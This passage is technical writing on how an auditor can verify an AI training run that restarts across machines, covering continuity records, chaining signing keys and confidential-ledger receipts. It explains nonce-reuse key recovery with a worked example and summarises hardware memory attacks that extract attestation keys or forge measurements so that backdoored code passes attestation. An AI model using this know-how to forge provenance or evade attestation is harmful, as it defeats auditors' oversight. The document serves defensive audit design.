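Recovering the signing key takes only simple arithmetic. For example, let n = 23, r = 3, h₁ = 10 and h₂ = 4, with signatures s₁ = 20 and s₂ = 5. Then the reused nonce is k = 6/15 mod 23 = 5, and the signing key is d = (20·5 − 10)/3 mod 23 = 7. In practice n has about 256 bits, but the calculation is just as easy. Anyone who has the two records, including the auditor, can recover the key and then sign in the run's name.

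SGX and TDX are designed to stop the host from copying a running program, while SEV-SNP relies on the migration agent for this.

An ordinary checkpoint can have the same effect if the signing code uses the random-number generator whose state the checkpoint restores. C then repeats B's nonces for steps 17,001 to 17,400. If the GPUs produce slightly different weights the second time, C signs a different hash with the same nonce, and the two signatures reveal the run signing key even though the restart was honest. The signing code needs its own generator, whose state never goes into a checkpoint.

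AES-GCM, the usual way to encrypt checkpoints, fails differently. It combines the data with a stream of bits that depends only on the key and the nonce. If C and D both encrypt a file with the same pair, the host can combine the two ciphertexts so that the streams cancel:

ciphertext₁ XOR ciphertext₂ = plaintext₁ XOR plaintext₂

If two files are encrypted with the same key and nonce, a host that knows or can guess part of one learns the same part of the other. The host can also calculate the secret value that AES-GCM uses to authenticate data, and then forge checkpoints that decrypt without error.

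There are several remedies, and each covers a different part of the problem:

- **Reseeding after a restore** gives each copy new randomness from its processor. The software has to do this before it signs or encrypts anything, and cannot rely on the host to announce the restore. Reseeding does not help if the nonce is a simple counter, because both copies continue from the same value. Putting the segment number in the nonce does, as long as no two machines have the same segment.
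- **Deterministic signatures** calculate k from the private key and the message, so different messages get different nonces even in two identical copies. This protects the ECDSA key, but both copies can still sign contradictory records.
- **New keys for each segment** prevent the resumed run from reusing an old nonce with an old key. C generates a new run signing key and a new key for its later checkpoints, and needs B's checkpoint key only to read the old files.

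A machine also needs to reseed its random number generator before it generates new keys. If C and D resume from the same memory image and generate their keys before reseeding, they generate the same keys.

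## Showing that signing keys from different segments belong to one run

Using a new run signing key for each segment limits the damage from a repeated nonce, but the auditor then has three public keys, one from each of machines A, B and C.

To connect the keys, the auditor has to establish three things about every segment after the first:

- Approved code on genuine hardware held the segment's private key.
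- That code was the only authorised successor to the previous segment.
- It started from the previous segment's final state.

Attestation evidence can show that approved code held the key, and matching checkpoint hashes can show where the segment started. It is harder to show that there was only one successor.

### What a continuity record contains

A continuity record is a signed statement that connects one segment to the one before it. The record for machine C would contain:

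| Field | Value for C |
|---|---|
| Run identity | A random number that stays the same for the whole run |
| Segment number | 3 |
| Public key | The public half of C's run signing key |
| Attestation evidence | C's evidence, covering the fields above and the starting checkpoint |
| Starting checkpoint | Hash of the checkpoint from step 17,000 |
| Ending checkpoint | Hash of the checkpoint from step 25,000 |
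| Authorisation | A signature from B or from a key service |

The data that C puts into its evidence should cover more than the public key:

hash(run identity, segment number, public key, starting checkpoint, challenge)

If the hash covers only the public key, whoever fills in the record could choose the other values. The random challenge is easy to leave out by mistake.

C's ending checkpoint isn't known when C starts, so the record has an opening part and a closing part. B fails without notice, so it never writes its closing part. But if B signed a ledger entry for every checkpoint, its last entry, for step 17,000, can take the place of the closing part.

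The closest published format is *Continuity Receipts* (Nikolaichuk, 2026), a proposal to the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols. It defines a record for restoring a sealed asset, such as a trained model or a database, on a new machine. The record includes hashes of the encrypted and decrypted data, the new TEE's measurement, a reference to the attestation result and the hash of the previous record. It has no field for the restored program's public key or a segment number, but issuers can add fields.

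The proposal is one person's draft from August 2026, and nobody has implemented the format. Nikolaichuk's own prototype has restored a 3-billion-parameter Llama model in Ireland from a copy sealed in Ohio, but it does not yet verify attestation evidence. None of the 26 attestation files he collected from three TEE families contains a challenge from a verifier.

Several of his rules would suit training runs:

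- The asset's identity must not be a hash of its contents, because the contents change. A checkpoint hash would therefore make a poor run identity.
- The issuer must calculate the hash of the restored data from the data itself, instead of copying the expected value from a file.
- The party that authorises the recovery should sign the record. A TEE can attest its own measurement, but it cannot credibly attest that the asset's owner chose it.
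- Issuers should also record failed attempts, because a history of successes would hide how often the asset was nearly lost.

In practice, each segment runs on many servers. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how machine-learning models were made, leaves attestation across several training nodes to future work. A single server could check the others' attestation evidence and hold the segment's signing key. The auditor can then verify one key per segment, but must either trust that server's code to have checked the other servers or keep all the evidence and check it again.

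### Four ways to authorise the next key

The main design choice is who authorises the next segment's key. The table covers the case where nobody can forge attestation evidence with a leaked hardware key.

| Construction | What a valid chain proves | Whom or what the auditor trusts | What a thief can forge with B's run signing key | If B dies before endorsing C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key carried throughout | Somebody with the run's key signed every record | Every machine that has held the key, and whatever moved it | Records for any segment | C continues if a copy of the key survives |
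| Each key endorses the next | The holder of each key chose the next key | The code on every earlier machine | B's records, and a false successor to B | The chain ends, unless B committed to the next key in advance |
| A key service certifies each key | The service accepted each key for its segment | The key service | B's records | C gets a certificate as usual |
| Attested keys in a public log | Approved code started each segment from the previous segment's last checkpoint | The approved code, the log and the people who check the log | B's records | C publishes its key as usual |

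B's records include its checkpoint entries, so a thief could try to register a false final checkpoint for B's segment in every construction. The ledger rejects entries from segment 2 once segment 3 has begun.

### One key carried throughout

In the simplest construction, each machine passes the same private key to the next, or a key service gives it to each new machine. The auditor then needs only one public key for the whole run, but anyone who steals the private key from any machine can sign for every segment.

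Attestation evidence from every machine proves that approved code on A, B and C had the key, but not that nobody else had it. *ExclaveFL* (2024) describes a similar danger in federated learning, where several parties train a model without pooling their data. Somebody who extracts an attested key from a TEE can send arbitrary model updates that still appear to come from attested code.

Virtual TPMs have long had this problem. A TPM's endorsement key identifies the chip and is used to establish trust in its other keys. VMware's *vSphere Virtual TPM (vTPM) Questions & Answers* describes this key as permanent and impossible to move to another TPM. But a virtual TPM is software, and operators want it to move with its virtual machine. If the key moves too, it no longer identifies one piece of hardware. Giving the virtual TPM a new key instead may leave outsiders unable to recognise the machine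 and may make secrets tied to the old key unusable.

*vTPM*, the paper that introduced one of the first designs, requires the system to protect the virtual TPM's data in transit and re-establish the chain of trust on the new platform. Copying the private key does neither by itself.

Current products use both approaches. In VMware's virtualisation software, a certificate authority provides the endorsement key. VMware says the key rarely changes after first use, because a change would invalidate stored secrets. However, according to VMware's import instructions, the software generates a new, unique endorsement key when an administrator imports a virtual machine from a template.

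Microsoft tells administrators of Hyper-V, its virtualisation software, to copy the certificates for a virtual TPM to every host that might receive the virtual machine. The file format normally includes the private keys, so the virtual TPM is probably only as safe as the least secure of those hosts. A run signing key that moves between TEEs has the same weakness, though the TEEs keep it from the hosts' administrators.

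### Each key endorses the next

Under this construction, A checks B's evidence and then signs a statement that names B's public key as the key for segment 2:

Sign(A's key; run identity, 2, B's public key, hash of checkpoint 10)

The signature covers both the key and the state that A hands over.

A must endorse only one successor, even if the host restarts it from old sealed state. It should then delete its private key. Otherwise, someone who stole the key long after the run could endorse a false successor. The auditor can guard against this by accepting only endorsements that the ledger recorded before segment 2 began.

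This works well for A's planned handover. B fails without warning, so it can't endorse C. C can't repair the chain by itself, because any machine can sign a statement that it follows B.

### Committing to the next key in advance

B can prepare for a sudden failure by committing to its successor's key soon after it starts. It signs and publishes:

commitment = hash(run identity, 3, next public key)

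After B fails, C reveals its public key, and the auditor checks that it gives the same hash. B does not have to be running, and the hash does not reveal the key beforehand.

Somebody has to keep the matching private key until then. If a key service keeps it, any approved replacement can use it, but the service must give it to only one machine, because two machines with the same key could both pass the check.

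Alternatively, a spare server can generate the key, seal the private half to its own chip and send B the public half. Only that server can then succeed B, which rules out a second successor on another machine, but the chain ends if the spare fails too. B could commit to several spares, but something else would then have to choose between them.

B should not generate the next key itself, because an attacker who read B's memory would obtain both private keys. If the next key is generated elsewhere, an attacker who steals only B's current key cannot name a different successor without contradicting B's published commitment to the next key. The auditor needs proof that B published this commitment before the theft, so B should record it in the ledger at the start of the segment.

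The commitment also doesn't specify which checkpoint C should load, because B makes the commitment near step 10,000, before the checkpoint from step 17,000 and its hash exist. C's starting state has to match B's last checkpoint entry, and C still has to prove that it runs approved code.

Advance commitment makes most sense when no key service can authorise successors. If a service already releases the checkpoint key, it can certify the run's new signing key in the same exchange.

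### A key service certifies each key

C generates its own key and sends its evidence to the service. The service checks the evidence, changes its record from segment 2 to segment 3, and signs the opening part of C's continuity record. The service needs nothing from B. The certificate is evidence that C is the sole successor only if the service never authorises the same segment twice.

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which runs a ledger on a group of TEEs, uses this structure for its nodes. Each node has its own signing key, and the service certifies it. Microsoft's *Verifying Transactions* explains how a user checks a receipt, which is a signed proof that the ledger contains a transaction:

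1. Hash the parts of the transaction.
2. Combine the result with the other hashes in the receipt to get the root of the ledger's hash tree.
3. Verify the node's signature over the root.
4. Check that the service certified the node's key.

The user must know the service's public key beforehand. A training auditor would similarly need the key service's public key, but would not have to get each machine's key from a trusted source.

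Anyone who steals the service's key can certify any number of false successors, so this key needs more protection than the run signing keys. Nikolaichuk warns that someone with the authority's key could register recoveries that never happened or leave out real ones. Revoking the key later does not remove the false records. He recommends publishing key changes and revocations in the same log, so a verifier can tell whether a key was valid when it signed.

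### When the service gets a new key

A key service can crash and lose its signing key, as B does. A training run could copy CCF's procedure for replacing its service key.

When too many CCF nodes fail at once, operators start a new network from a surviving copy of the ledger. The copies may differ in length. Microsoft's *Disaster Recovery* recommends using the last leader's copy, or the longest one if the last leader is unknown. The new network has a new service key, and all users need its certificate.

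The organisations that govern the service then vote on the change. Microsoft's *Accepting Recovery and Submitting Shares* explains that the proposal contains both the old and the new service certificates. The ledger records the proposal, so an auditor can see where the key changed. CCF also will not start the recovery from a snapshot that the old service's nodes did not sign. After the vote, members must submit enough recovery shares to decrypt the private part of the ledger.

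Once the service reopens, its new key endorses the old one. In Microsoft's source code for CCF, the new key signs the old public key and the IDs of the first and last transactions that it covers. A verifier with an old receipt works backwards:

1. Use the current service key to verify its endorsement of the previous key.
2. Take the previous key from that endorsement and use it to verify the next older one.
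3. Stop at the key whose range includes the transaction.

The service also checks that neighbouring ranges join without a gap. The sample verification function in Microsoft's tests checks only the signatures, so an auditor who copies it should add a range check.

The new key has to sign because the old one may no longer exist. But anyone can sign another party's public key, so this endorsement is useful only to a verifier who already trusts the new key. In CCF, the members' vote gives the verifier a reason to trust the new key. If C signed B's public key in the same way, the auditor would still need proof that C was the authorised successor.

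A complete chain of endorsements does not prove that the recovered ledger was complete. CCF calculates the end of the old key's range from the transaction that created the new service. If the operators recover a shortened ledger, that range ends earlier but still joins the next one.

Old receipts can reveal which part of the ledger is missing after a recovery. Microsoft's *Receipts* advises users to ask the new service about transactions for which they have receipts. If the service reports that a transaction is invalid, the old receipt proves that the recovery removed it. If the service returns a different root for the same transaction ID, the two signatures prove that the ledger forked.

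The auditor should therefore collect receipts during the training run. If the key service lost the entry for checkpoint 17 and instructed C to start from checkpoint 16, a receipt for checkpoint 17 would reveal the loss. An auditor who asked for receipts only at the end could miss a gap in the service's history.

CCF also stores the last signed root of the old ledger, according to Microsoft's *Built-in Maps*. The new service therefore has a link to its predecessor's state as well as to its key, much as a continuity record does.

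### Attested keys in a public log

In the last construction, C generates a short-lived key, obtains evidence that covers the key and the starting checkpoint, and publishes its record in an append-only log. The auditor connects C to B by matching C's starting hash to the hash in B's last checkpoint entry. This construction needs no signature from an earlier machine or a key service.

In this design, C can use the log's latest root hash instead of a challenge sent by another party. The hash proves that the evidence is newer than that version of the log.

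The log arranges its entries in a hash tree and supports two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof contains the hashes needed to calculate the root from one entry, about 20 for a log with a million entries. A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log extends an earlier one. Without consistency proofs, an operator could rebuild the log with an altered history and issue new inclusion proofs for it.

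The developer can publish just a hash of each continuity record and give the auditor the full record. The IETF draft *CCF Profile for COSE Receipts* (2026) defines a format for receipts from CCF ledgers, in which each entry consists of a hash of the submitted data and two internal values that an ordinary verifier can ignore. Microsoft's Azure confidential ledger service already runs on CCF.

Microsoft's *Verify Azure Confidential Ledger write transaction receipts* includes sample code for checking those receipts. Microsoft is retiring a related service, Managed CCF, and recommends that its customers move to Azure confidential ledger.

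The log does not check the record's contents. Nikolaichuk stresses that a receipt proves only that a particular issuer's statement has a particular position in the log. A record can have a valid receipt even if the recovery never happened or the attestation evidence is invalid. The auditor therefore has to check the evidence, and somebody has to keep it for as long as the record matters.

C should wait for the log's receipt before it starts training, because otherwise the host could run C without leaving a record. This means a log outage delays every restart. Nikolaichuk accepts this delay, but advises using more than one log and deciding in advance whether an emergency recovery may go ahead without a receipt.

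Anyone can see from a public log of restarts when a run's machines failed and how often, even if a random run identity hides the project's name. Developers who consider this sensitive can use a log that only the auditor and a few other parties can read.

### Is a chain of checkpoints enough?

An auditor usually cares about how a model got its weights, and only indirectly about who signed the records. If approved code calculated every checkpoint correctly from the one before, the auditor arguably does not need to connect the signing keys. Keys can leak, whereas anybody with the data and enough computing power can repeat a training step and compare the result.

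*Training Witnesses* (2026) takes this approach. The trainer records a fingerprint of the training state at every step, and a verifier checks a random sample of steps. If a fraction f of the steps is false and the verifier samples n of them, the chance of missing every false step is about:

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 100 of 25,000 steps are false and 1,000 are sampled, the chance of missing every false step is about 1.8%, assuming the check always detects a false step in the sample.

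This kind of evidence also fills a gap in attestation. *ExclaveFL* points out that attestation evidence describes the program at launch and is hard to connect to the final model. An auditor with only attestation evidence would have to rerun the training and check whether it produced the same model.

But C and D can both pass such a check, because each can start from the checkpoint of step 17,000, run approved code and calculate every later step correctly. Matching checkpoints prove that a model descends from the run, but the auditor needs other evidence to establish which descendant was authorised.

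Recomputation also cannot recover facts that leave no trace in the weights, such as who approved a rollback. The auditor has to rely on signed records for those.

B's key therefore does not have to endorse C's key, as the objection says. The auditor needs proof of the state and an authorised successor, and either a key service or a log with conditional updates can authorise the successor. For the example run, the best choice is probably a key service that certifies a new key for each segment and publishes every certificate in a log. The auditor can then check the service's decisions without relying on anything B did just before it stopped.

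### Checking the A, B and C records

Suppose the run uses this combination. The auditor starts with the service's public key, the list of approved measurements, and a recent root hash of the log from an independent source. The log contains these records, where d₁₀ is the hash of checkpoint 10, from step 10,000:

| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | A | B | C |
| Starting hash | d₀ | d₁₀ | d₁₇ |
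| Ending hash | d₁₀ | d₁₇ | d₂₅ |
| Source of the ending hash | A's closing part | B's last checkpoint entry | C's closing part |

For segment 1, the auditor verifies the service's certificate for A's key and A's attestation evidence. The data in the evidence must equal the hash of the run identity, segment number, public key, starting hash and challenge. The starting hash, d₀, must match the initial weights and configuration that the developer declared. The auditor then verifies A's training records with A's public key and takes d₁₀ from the closing part.

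**Segment 2.** The auditor repeats the checks with B's key and confirms that B started from d₁₀. B left no closing part, so the auditor uses B's last checkpoint entry, d₁₇, instead. B also signed genuine records for steps 17,001 to 17,400, but no saved checkpoint includes those steps, so the auditor keeps the records separate from the run's main history.

**Segment 3.** C has a certificate for the next segment number and started from d₁₇. Its records begin at step 17,001 and replace B's last 400. Each record needs both a segment number and a step number so that readers can tell the two sets apart. CCF's transaction IDs work similarly. When the network elects a new leader, it may reuse a sequence number, but the first part of the ID changes, so 2.18 and 3.18 are different transactions.

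Finally, the auditor compares the released model with the weights at the end of segment 3. The last checkpoint also contains the optimizer's state, which developers normally do not release, so C should sign a separate hash of the weights. If the developer converted the weights to a smaller number format for release, the auditor has to repeat the conversion before making the comparison.

Nikolaichuk requires verifiers to distinguish between what they checked, what the issuer only claimed, and what they could not check. In this run, the auditor has checked the signatures and the matching hashes. The issuer only claims that B failed at step 17,400. If the provider has deleted a piece of attestation evidence and only its hash remains, the auditor cannot check that evidence.

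### Adding a second successor to B

Suppose the host starts machine D from checkpoint 17 as well. D runs the same approved code and has obtained the checkpoint key, perhaps from an old copy of the key service. The constructions differ in what D can sign and how the auditor could find out.

| Construction | What D can produce | What would expose D |
|---|---|---|
| One key carried throughout | Valid signatures, if D also has the run's key | Conflicting records for the same segment and step |
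| Each key endorses the next | No valid link, unless B endorsed D or D has the key B committed to | Two endorsements by B, or conflicting records under the committed key |
| A key service certifies each key | Nothing with a valid certificate, unless the service has lost its record of C | Two certificates for segment 3 |
| Attested keys in a public log | A valid entry | Two entries for segment 3 with the same starting hash |

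With the first three constructions, a developer could withhold D's records from the auditor, who can detect the conflict only by obtaining both sets of records. With a log, the auditor can look up every entry for the run without asking the developer. If the log also accepts only one opening record for each segment number, it rejects D's entry.

The developer might instead present D as segment 4 and claim that C failed before saving anything, which would look like an ordinary restart from checkpoint 17. But once the log accepts segment 4, it rejects new checkpoints from C, so the developer cannot register both branches as the continuing run. If C has already registered checkpoint 18, D's starting hash no longer matches the latest entry.

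D can also train without registering. No log can prevent that, but D then has no accepted record for its model. If the developer releases D's model with C's records, the model's weights will not match the final hash that C signed.

A dishonest log operator could still show C's entry to the auditor and D's entry to a customer. Each would receive a valid inclusion proof, but for a different version of the log. They would discover the fork only by comparing root hashes through a channel the operator does not control, or by relying on independent parties who regularly make that comparison.

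## Leaked hardware keys and firmware updates during a long run

The auditor's checks on A, B and C all rely on attestation evidence, which is only as trustworthy as the hardware attestation key that signs it. Anyone who extracts such a key can make an ordinary computer look like an approved TEE. If a key leaks, the auditor has to decide which parts of the run can still be trusted, possibly months after the machines are no longer available.

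### The memory attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's memory module and its slot. The attacker needs physical access to the inside of the server to install it.

| Attack | Targets | Equipment cost | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | SGX on 3rd-generation Intel Xeon servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory |
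| WireTap | The same | Under $1,000 | The key with which Intel's quoting enclave signs evidence |
| TEE.fail | SGX and TDX on 5th-generation Xeon, and SEV-SNP on AMD Zen 5, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel certification key, and signing keys from inside an SEV-SNP guest |

KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, reports the attack's cost. The researchers had published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Battering RAM showed that the hardware was still exposed after Intel and AMD had issued software fixes. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* gives the cost of WireTap, and eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* identifies the stolen key.

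The attacks exploit how server processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext under the same key. An attacker who watches the memory can therefore recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them. SGX on consumer processors resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

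TEE.fail matters most for training because it affects confidential VMs on recent servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted an Intel machine's Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign SGX and TDX evidence. With it, they could sign any evidence they liked on a computer without a TEE. Intel's attestation service rated the machine "UpToDate", so checking its TCB version would not have exposed the forgery.

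The researchers also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and ran GPU work without protection. On AMD, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, while it ran inside a guest. A training run's signing key held in a guest's memory would be a similar target.

Intel responded to Battering RAM and WireTap by saying that such physical attacks were out of scope and that it did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It suggested turning on cryptographic integrity, a memory mode that gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel repeated its position in *TEE.fail* (2025) and added 4th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 to the list of affected processors. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because it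 also considers physical attacks out of scope.

### A cheaper attack in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents an interposer whose parts cost $159. An attacker can install it in minutes during a single visit, then do everything else in software. It runs at the memory's normal speed, which makes it harder to notice than earlier DDR5 interposers, which slowed the memory.

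DDRop is in effect a rollback attack inside a running machine. It silently discards writes to memory, so the processor continues with old data that still decrypts correctly.

On TDX, the researchers used DDRop to turn on debugging for somebody else's guest, which let the host read the guest's memory without changing its attestation evidence. They also gave their own guest the measurement of a legitimate program, so a program with a backdoor could pass attestation. Cryptographic integrity mode stops the debugging attack but not the forged measurement. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack has a more limited effect on SEV-SNP and that Intel and AMD again consider it outside their threat models.

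The vendors' position leaves a large security gap for a training run in a rented data centre, where the host's employees can open the servers.

### What one compromised machine exposes

Suppose an attacker reads B's protected memory at step 12,500 and obtains the checkpoint key K. The host already has the encrypted files, so the attacker and host together can read every checkpoint encrypted under K, including those A saved earlier and those C will save later. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the same problem in Secret, a blockchain network whose nodes all share one master key. They extracted one node's private key and used it to obtain the master key.

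The attacker also has B's run signing key, and can use it to forge B's training records or register an altered checkpoint from step 17,000. If each key endorses the next, the attacker can also endorse a false successor.

Extracting the hardware attestation key does more lasting damage because the attacker can then pose as a new machine running approved code, request K from the key service, and have a new run signing key certified for a later segment.

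C cannot repair any of this by running correctly. Its evidence shows that it loaded the checkpoint with hash d₁₇ and trained correctly from there, but if the attacker had altered that checkpoint, C would have spent 8,000 steps training the altered model.

Recomputation can verify the training state. Someone with the data could start from A's last checkpoint, repeat steps 10,001 to 17,000, and compare the hash of the result with d₁₇. If the hashes match, B's checkpoint was correct even though B was compromised. This requires exactly reproducible training and repeating 28% of the run's steps, and it cannot make the leaked secrets confidential again.

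### How much the auditor has to discard

The auditor cannot rely on the weights after step 10,000 until somebody recomputes B's segment, whichever construction links the signing keys. The constructions differ in how many signed records the auditor loses. The table assumes that the attacker has B's run signing key but no hardware attestation key.

| Construction | Records to discard | Are C's records usable if recomputation confirms d₁₇? |
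|---|---|---|
| One key carried throughout | Every segment's, except records that a log received before the leak | No, because the attacker could have signed them |
| Each key endorses the next | B's and C's | Only with other proof that C was the authorised successor, such as a commitment that B logged before the leak |
| A key service certifies each key | B's | Yes |
| Attested keys in a public log | B's | Yes, if the log has no competing entry for segment 3 |

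In every row, the auditor can keep any of B's records that reached the log before the leak if the date of the leak is known, but often it isn't.

If the hardware attestation key leaked as well, the key service may have certified an impostor, and the log may contain an impostor's entry. The auditor then has to discard every segment whose evidence depends on that key, even those that supposedly ran on a different machine. This is manageable when each machine has its own key, but a leaked VLEK could cast doubt on every segment the provider hosted.

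### What a new checkpoint key recovers

After discovering the leak, the developer can have C load the checkpoint from step 17,000 and encrypt all later checkpoints under a new key. The attacker can't read those files if C generates the new key independently and doesn't wrap it under K. The key service must also refuse to release the new key to B, or to anyone presenting evidence that traces back to B's hardware key.

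The new key does not make the old files secret again. Re-encrypting them is pointless if the host has kept copies, and the attacker already has the model as it was at step 17,000, 68% of the way through training. The new key also does not show whether the state that C loaded was correct.

Changing the key for every segment from the start limits the damage somewhat. B would need A's key only for the checkpoint from step 10,000, so if every checkpoint also had its own key, A's earlier checkpoints would stay secret, though these are usually less valuable than later ones. More importantly, C's checkpoints are already safe when somebody discovers the leak, which may happen long after the run has ended.

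### A thousand machines

Large runs give an attacker many machines to choose from. If each of 1,000 machines independently has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, the chance that all of them are sound is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If each machine has a 0.1% chance of leaking the shared key K during a run, the chance that none of 60 servers leaks it is about 94%. For that chance to reach 99% with 1,000 machines, the risk for each would have to be about one in 100,000. The 0.1% is only an illustration, since nobody has published a measured rate. The machine count should cover every machine that ever held K, including replacements and enrolled spares.

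However, compromises may not be independent. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest data-centre staff, supply-chain tampering and access compelled by law enforcement as ways to install an interposer. Any of these could affect a whole building or delivery of servers. A firmware flaw can affect every machine of the same model.

If all 1,000 machines could only fail together, the chance that all were secure would be 99.9%, but a single failure would expose everything. Group protections such as ROTE and Nimble also help little if one technician can access every machine in the group.

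An attacker may not need a machine in the run. If the release policy accepts any genuine processor with the right measurement and TCB version, a key extracted from a privately owned server elsewhere is enough. Chuang and colleagues therefore suggest accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places, or verifying the machine's location. Intel says that platform owners can show during attestation which platforms they control. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse machines across different kinds of TEE, arguing that a hardware fix is unlikely soon.

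These measures keep out strangers' machines, but a dishonest host can still endorse a server it has tampered with. An auditor who doesn't trust the host needs someone else to inspect the servers, and probably to seal them too.

The machines also have to verify which machine they are connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar, who found that an attacker can divert a connection meant for a sound server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to a connection, and none prevented this. If A accepts any machine that runs the right code, it could similarly deposit K with a compromised copy of the key service. The training software would be safer if it contained the public key of the specific key service it should use.

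### Recovering trust after a firmware update

Vendors respond to a firmware flaw with TCB recovery, which gives repaired machines new keys so that verifiers can tell them from unrepaired ones:

1. The vendor fixes the firmware and raises its security version number.
2. The operator installs the update. The machine derives a new hardware attestation key for the new version, and the vendor certifies it.
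3. Verifiers raise their minimum version and reject evidence from older ones.

For this to work, somebody who extracted a key from the old firmware must not be able to calculate the new key. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how AMD arranges this. Each SEV-SNP chip contains a secret root seed, and the chip hashes it more times for older versions. For a single layer of firmware, in simplified form:

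seed for version v = the root seed, hashed 255 − v times

The seed for firmware version 4 is the root seed hashed 251 times, and the seed for version 3 is the root seed hashed 252 times. Newer firmware can hash its seed once more to get the previous version's seed, but someone who steals the version 3 seed cannot reverse the hash to get the version 4 seed. The original SEV had a single fixed key, so a firmware update could not shut out someone who had already extracted it.

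After a firmware update, the machine can still unseal its older data. But somebody who extracted the old secrets can probably derive the same sealing keys, and the update doesn't change files that the host copied earlier. After an update that fixes a serious flaw, the training software should open its old wrapped keys, generate a new checkpoint key, and wrap it with a sealing key tied to the new firmware version.

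If the key service raises its minimum version during a run before the operator has patched the spare servers, the next crash can leave the run with no machine that qualifies for K. The operator should patch and attest the spares first, move the run to them at a planned checkpoint, and then have the service reject the old version. The run remains exposed to the flaw until that last step.

### When a new version number is not enough

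TCB recovery can handle flaws like Fabricked. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how a malicious host could use software alone to read and write a guest's memory and forge attestation reports, with a 100% success rate. The researchers confirmed the flaw on Zen 5 processors, and AMD's advisory lists updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4 as well. Once a verifier requires the fixed version, an unpatched machine should no longer pass verification.

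BadFuse, Shen and Qin's own attack, is harder to recover from because it extracts the root seed itself. On EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, a host could run old, vulnerable firmware and obtain the seed without physical access. The attacker can then calculate the key for any version, including those AMD has yet to release, so raising the minimum version does not exclude that chip. The verifier has to reject the chip by its identity or, because a report does not show which seeds have leaked, stop accepting Milan altogether.

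A leaked seed might also affect other machines. The chip's own key protects the VLEK on its way from AMD, so an attacker with one chip's root seed could probably obtain the provider's VLEK and sign reports with it.

TCB recovery does not help against the memory attacks, because there is no patched version for a verifier to require. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine. A server that has been attacked can report the same latest version as one that has not.

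### Judging old evidence later

An auditor may examine a run years after it ended, when certificates have expired and the vendor has published new flaws. To check B's evidence as a verifier would have checked it at the time, the auditor needs an archive of:

- the complete evidence for B's processor and GPUs, not just its hash
- the vendor's certificates for B's hardware attestation key, up to the root
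- the revocation lists then in force, which name the certificates that the vendor had withdrawn
- the vendor's statement of which TCB versions were current
- the approved measurements, the release policy, and the source code needed to reproduce the measurements
- trusted timestamps for all of these

The training software or the key service should save this material at the start of each segment, because the vendor may later overwrite its lists and status data.

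A trusted timestamp is a signed statement from an outside service that a certain hash existed at a certain time. B can't provide this itself, because the host normally supplies its clock. A receipt from a public log serves the same purpose if independent parties record the log's root hash every day. The timestamp service's key will eventually expire or weaken, so whoever keeps the archive has to timestamp the archive again before then.

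The auditor can use this archive to establish whether B's evidence was trusted when B signed it, but whether it is still trusted also depends on what people have learned since. The table applies this distinction to evidence that B signed and timestamped in March.

| What happened | Trusted when signed? | Trusted now? |
|---|---|---|
| B's certificate expired in June | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody extracted B's hardware key in April, and the vendor revoked it in June | Yes | Yes, if the auditor can establish that the theft was in April |
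| In June, researchers disclosed a flaw that B's firmware already had in March | Yes | Only if something else rules out an attack in March |
| The vendor had already revoked B's certificate in February | No | No |

In the April case, the timestamp prevents the thief from backdating forged evidence to March. The revocation date would be too late a cut-off, because the thief could have forged evidence throughout April and May.

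A timestamp helps much less with a flaw that existed all along. ETH Zurich reported the Fabricked attack to AMD in August 2025 and disclosed it in April 2026. Between those dates, evidence from an affected machine could have passed every available check, even though the researchers already knew how to forge it. The auditor would need other grounds for accepting that part of the run, such as recomputation or a reason to trust whoever controlled the host.
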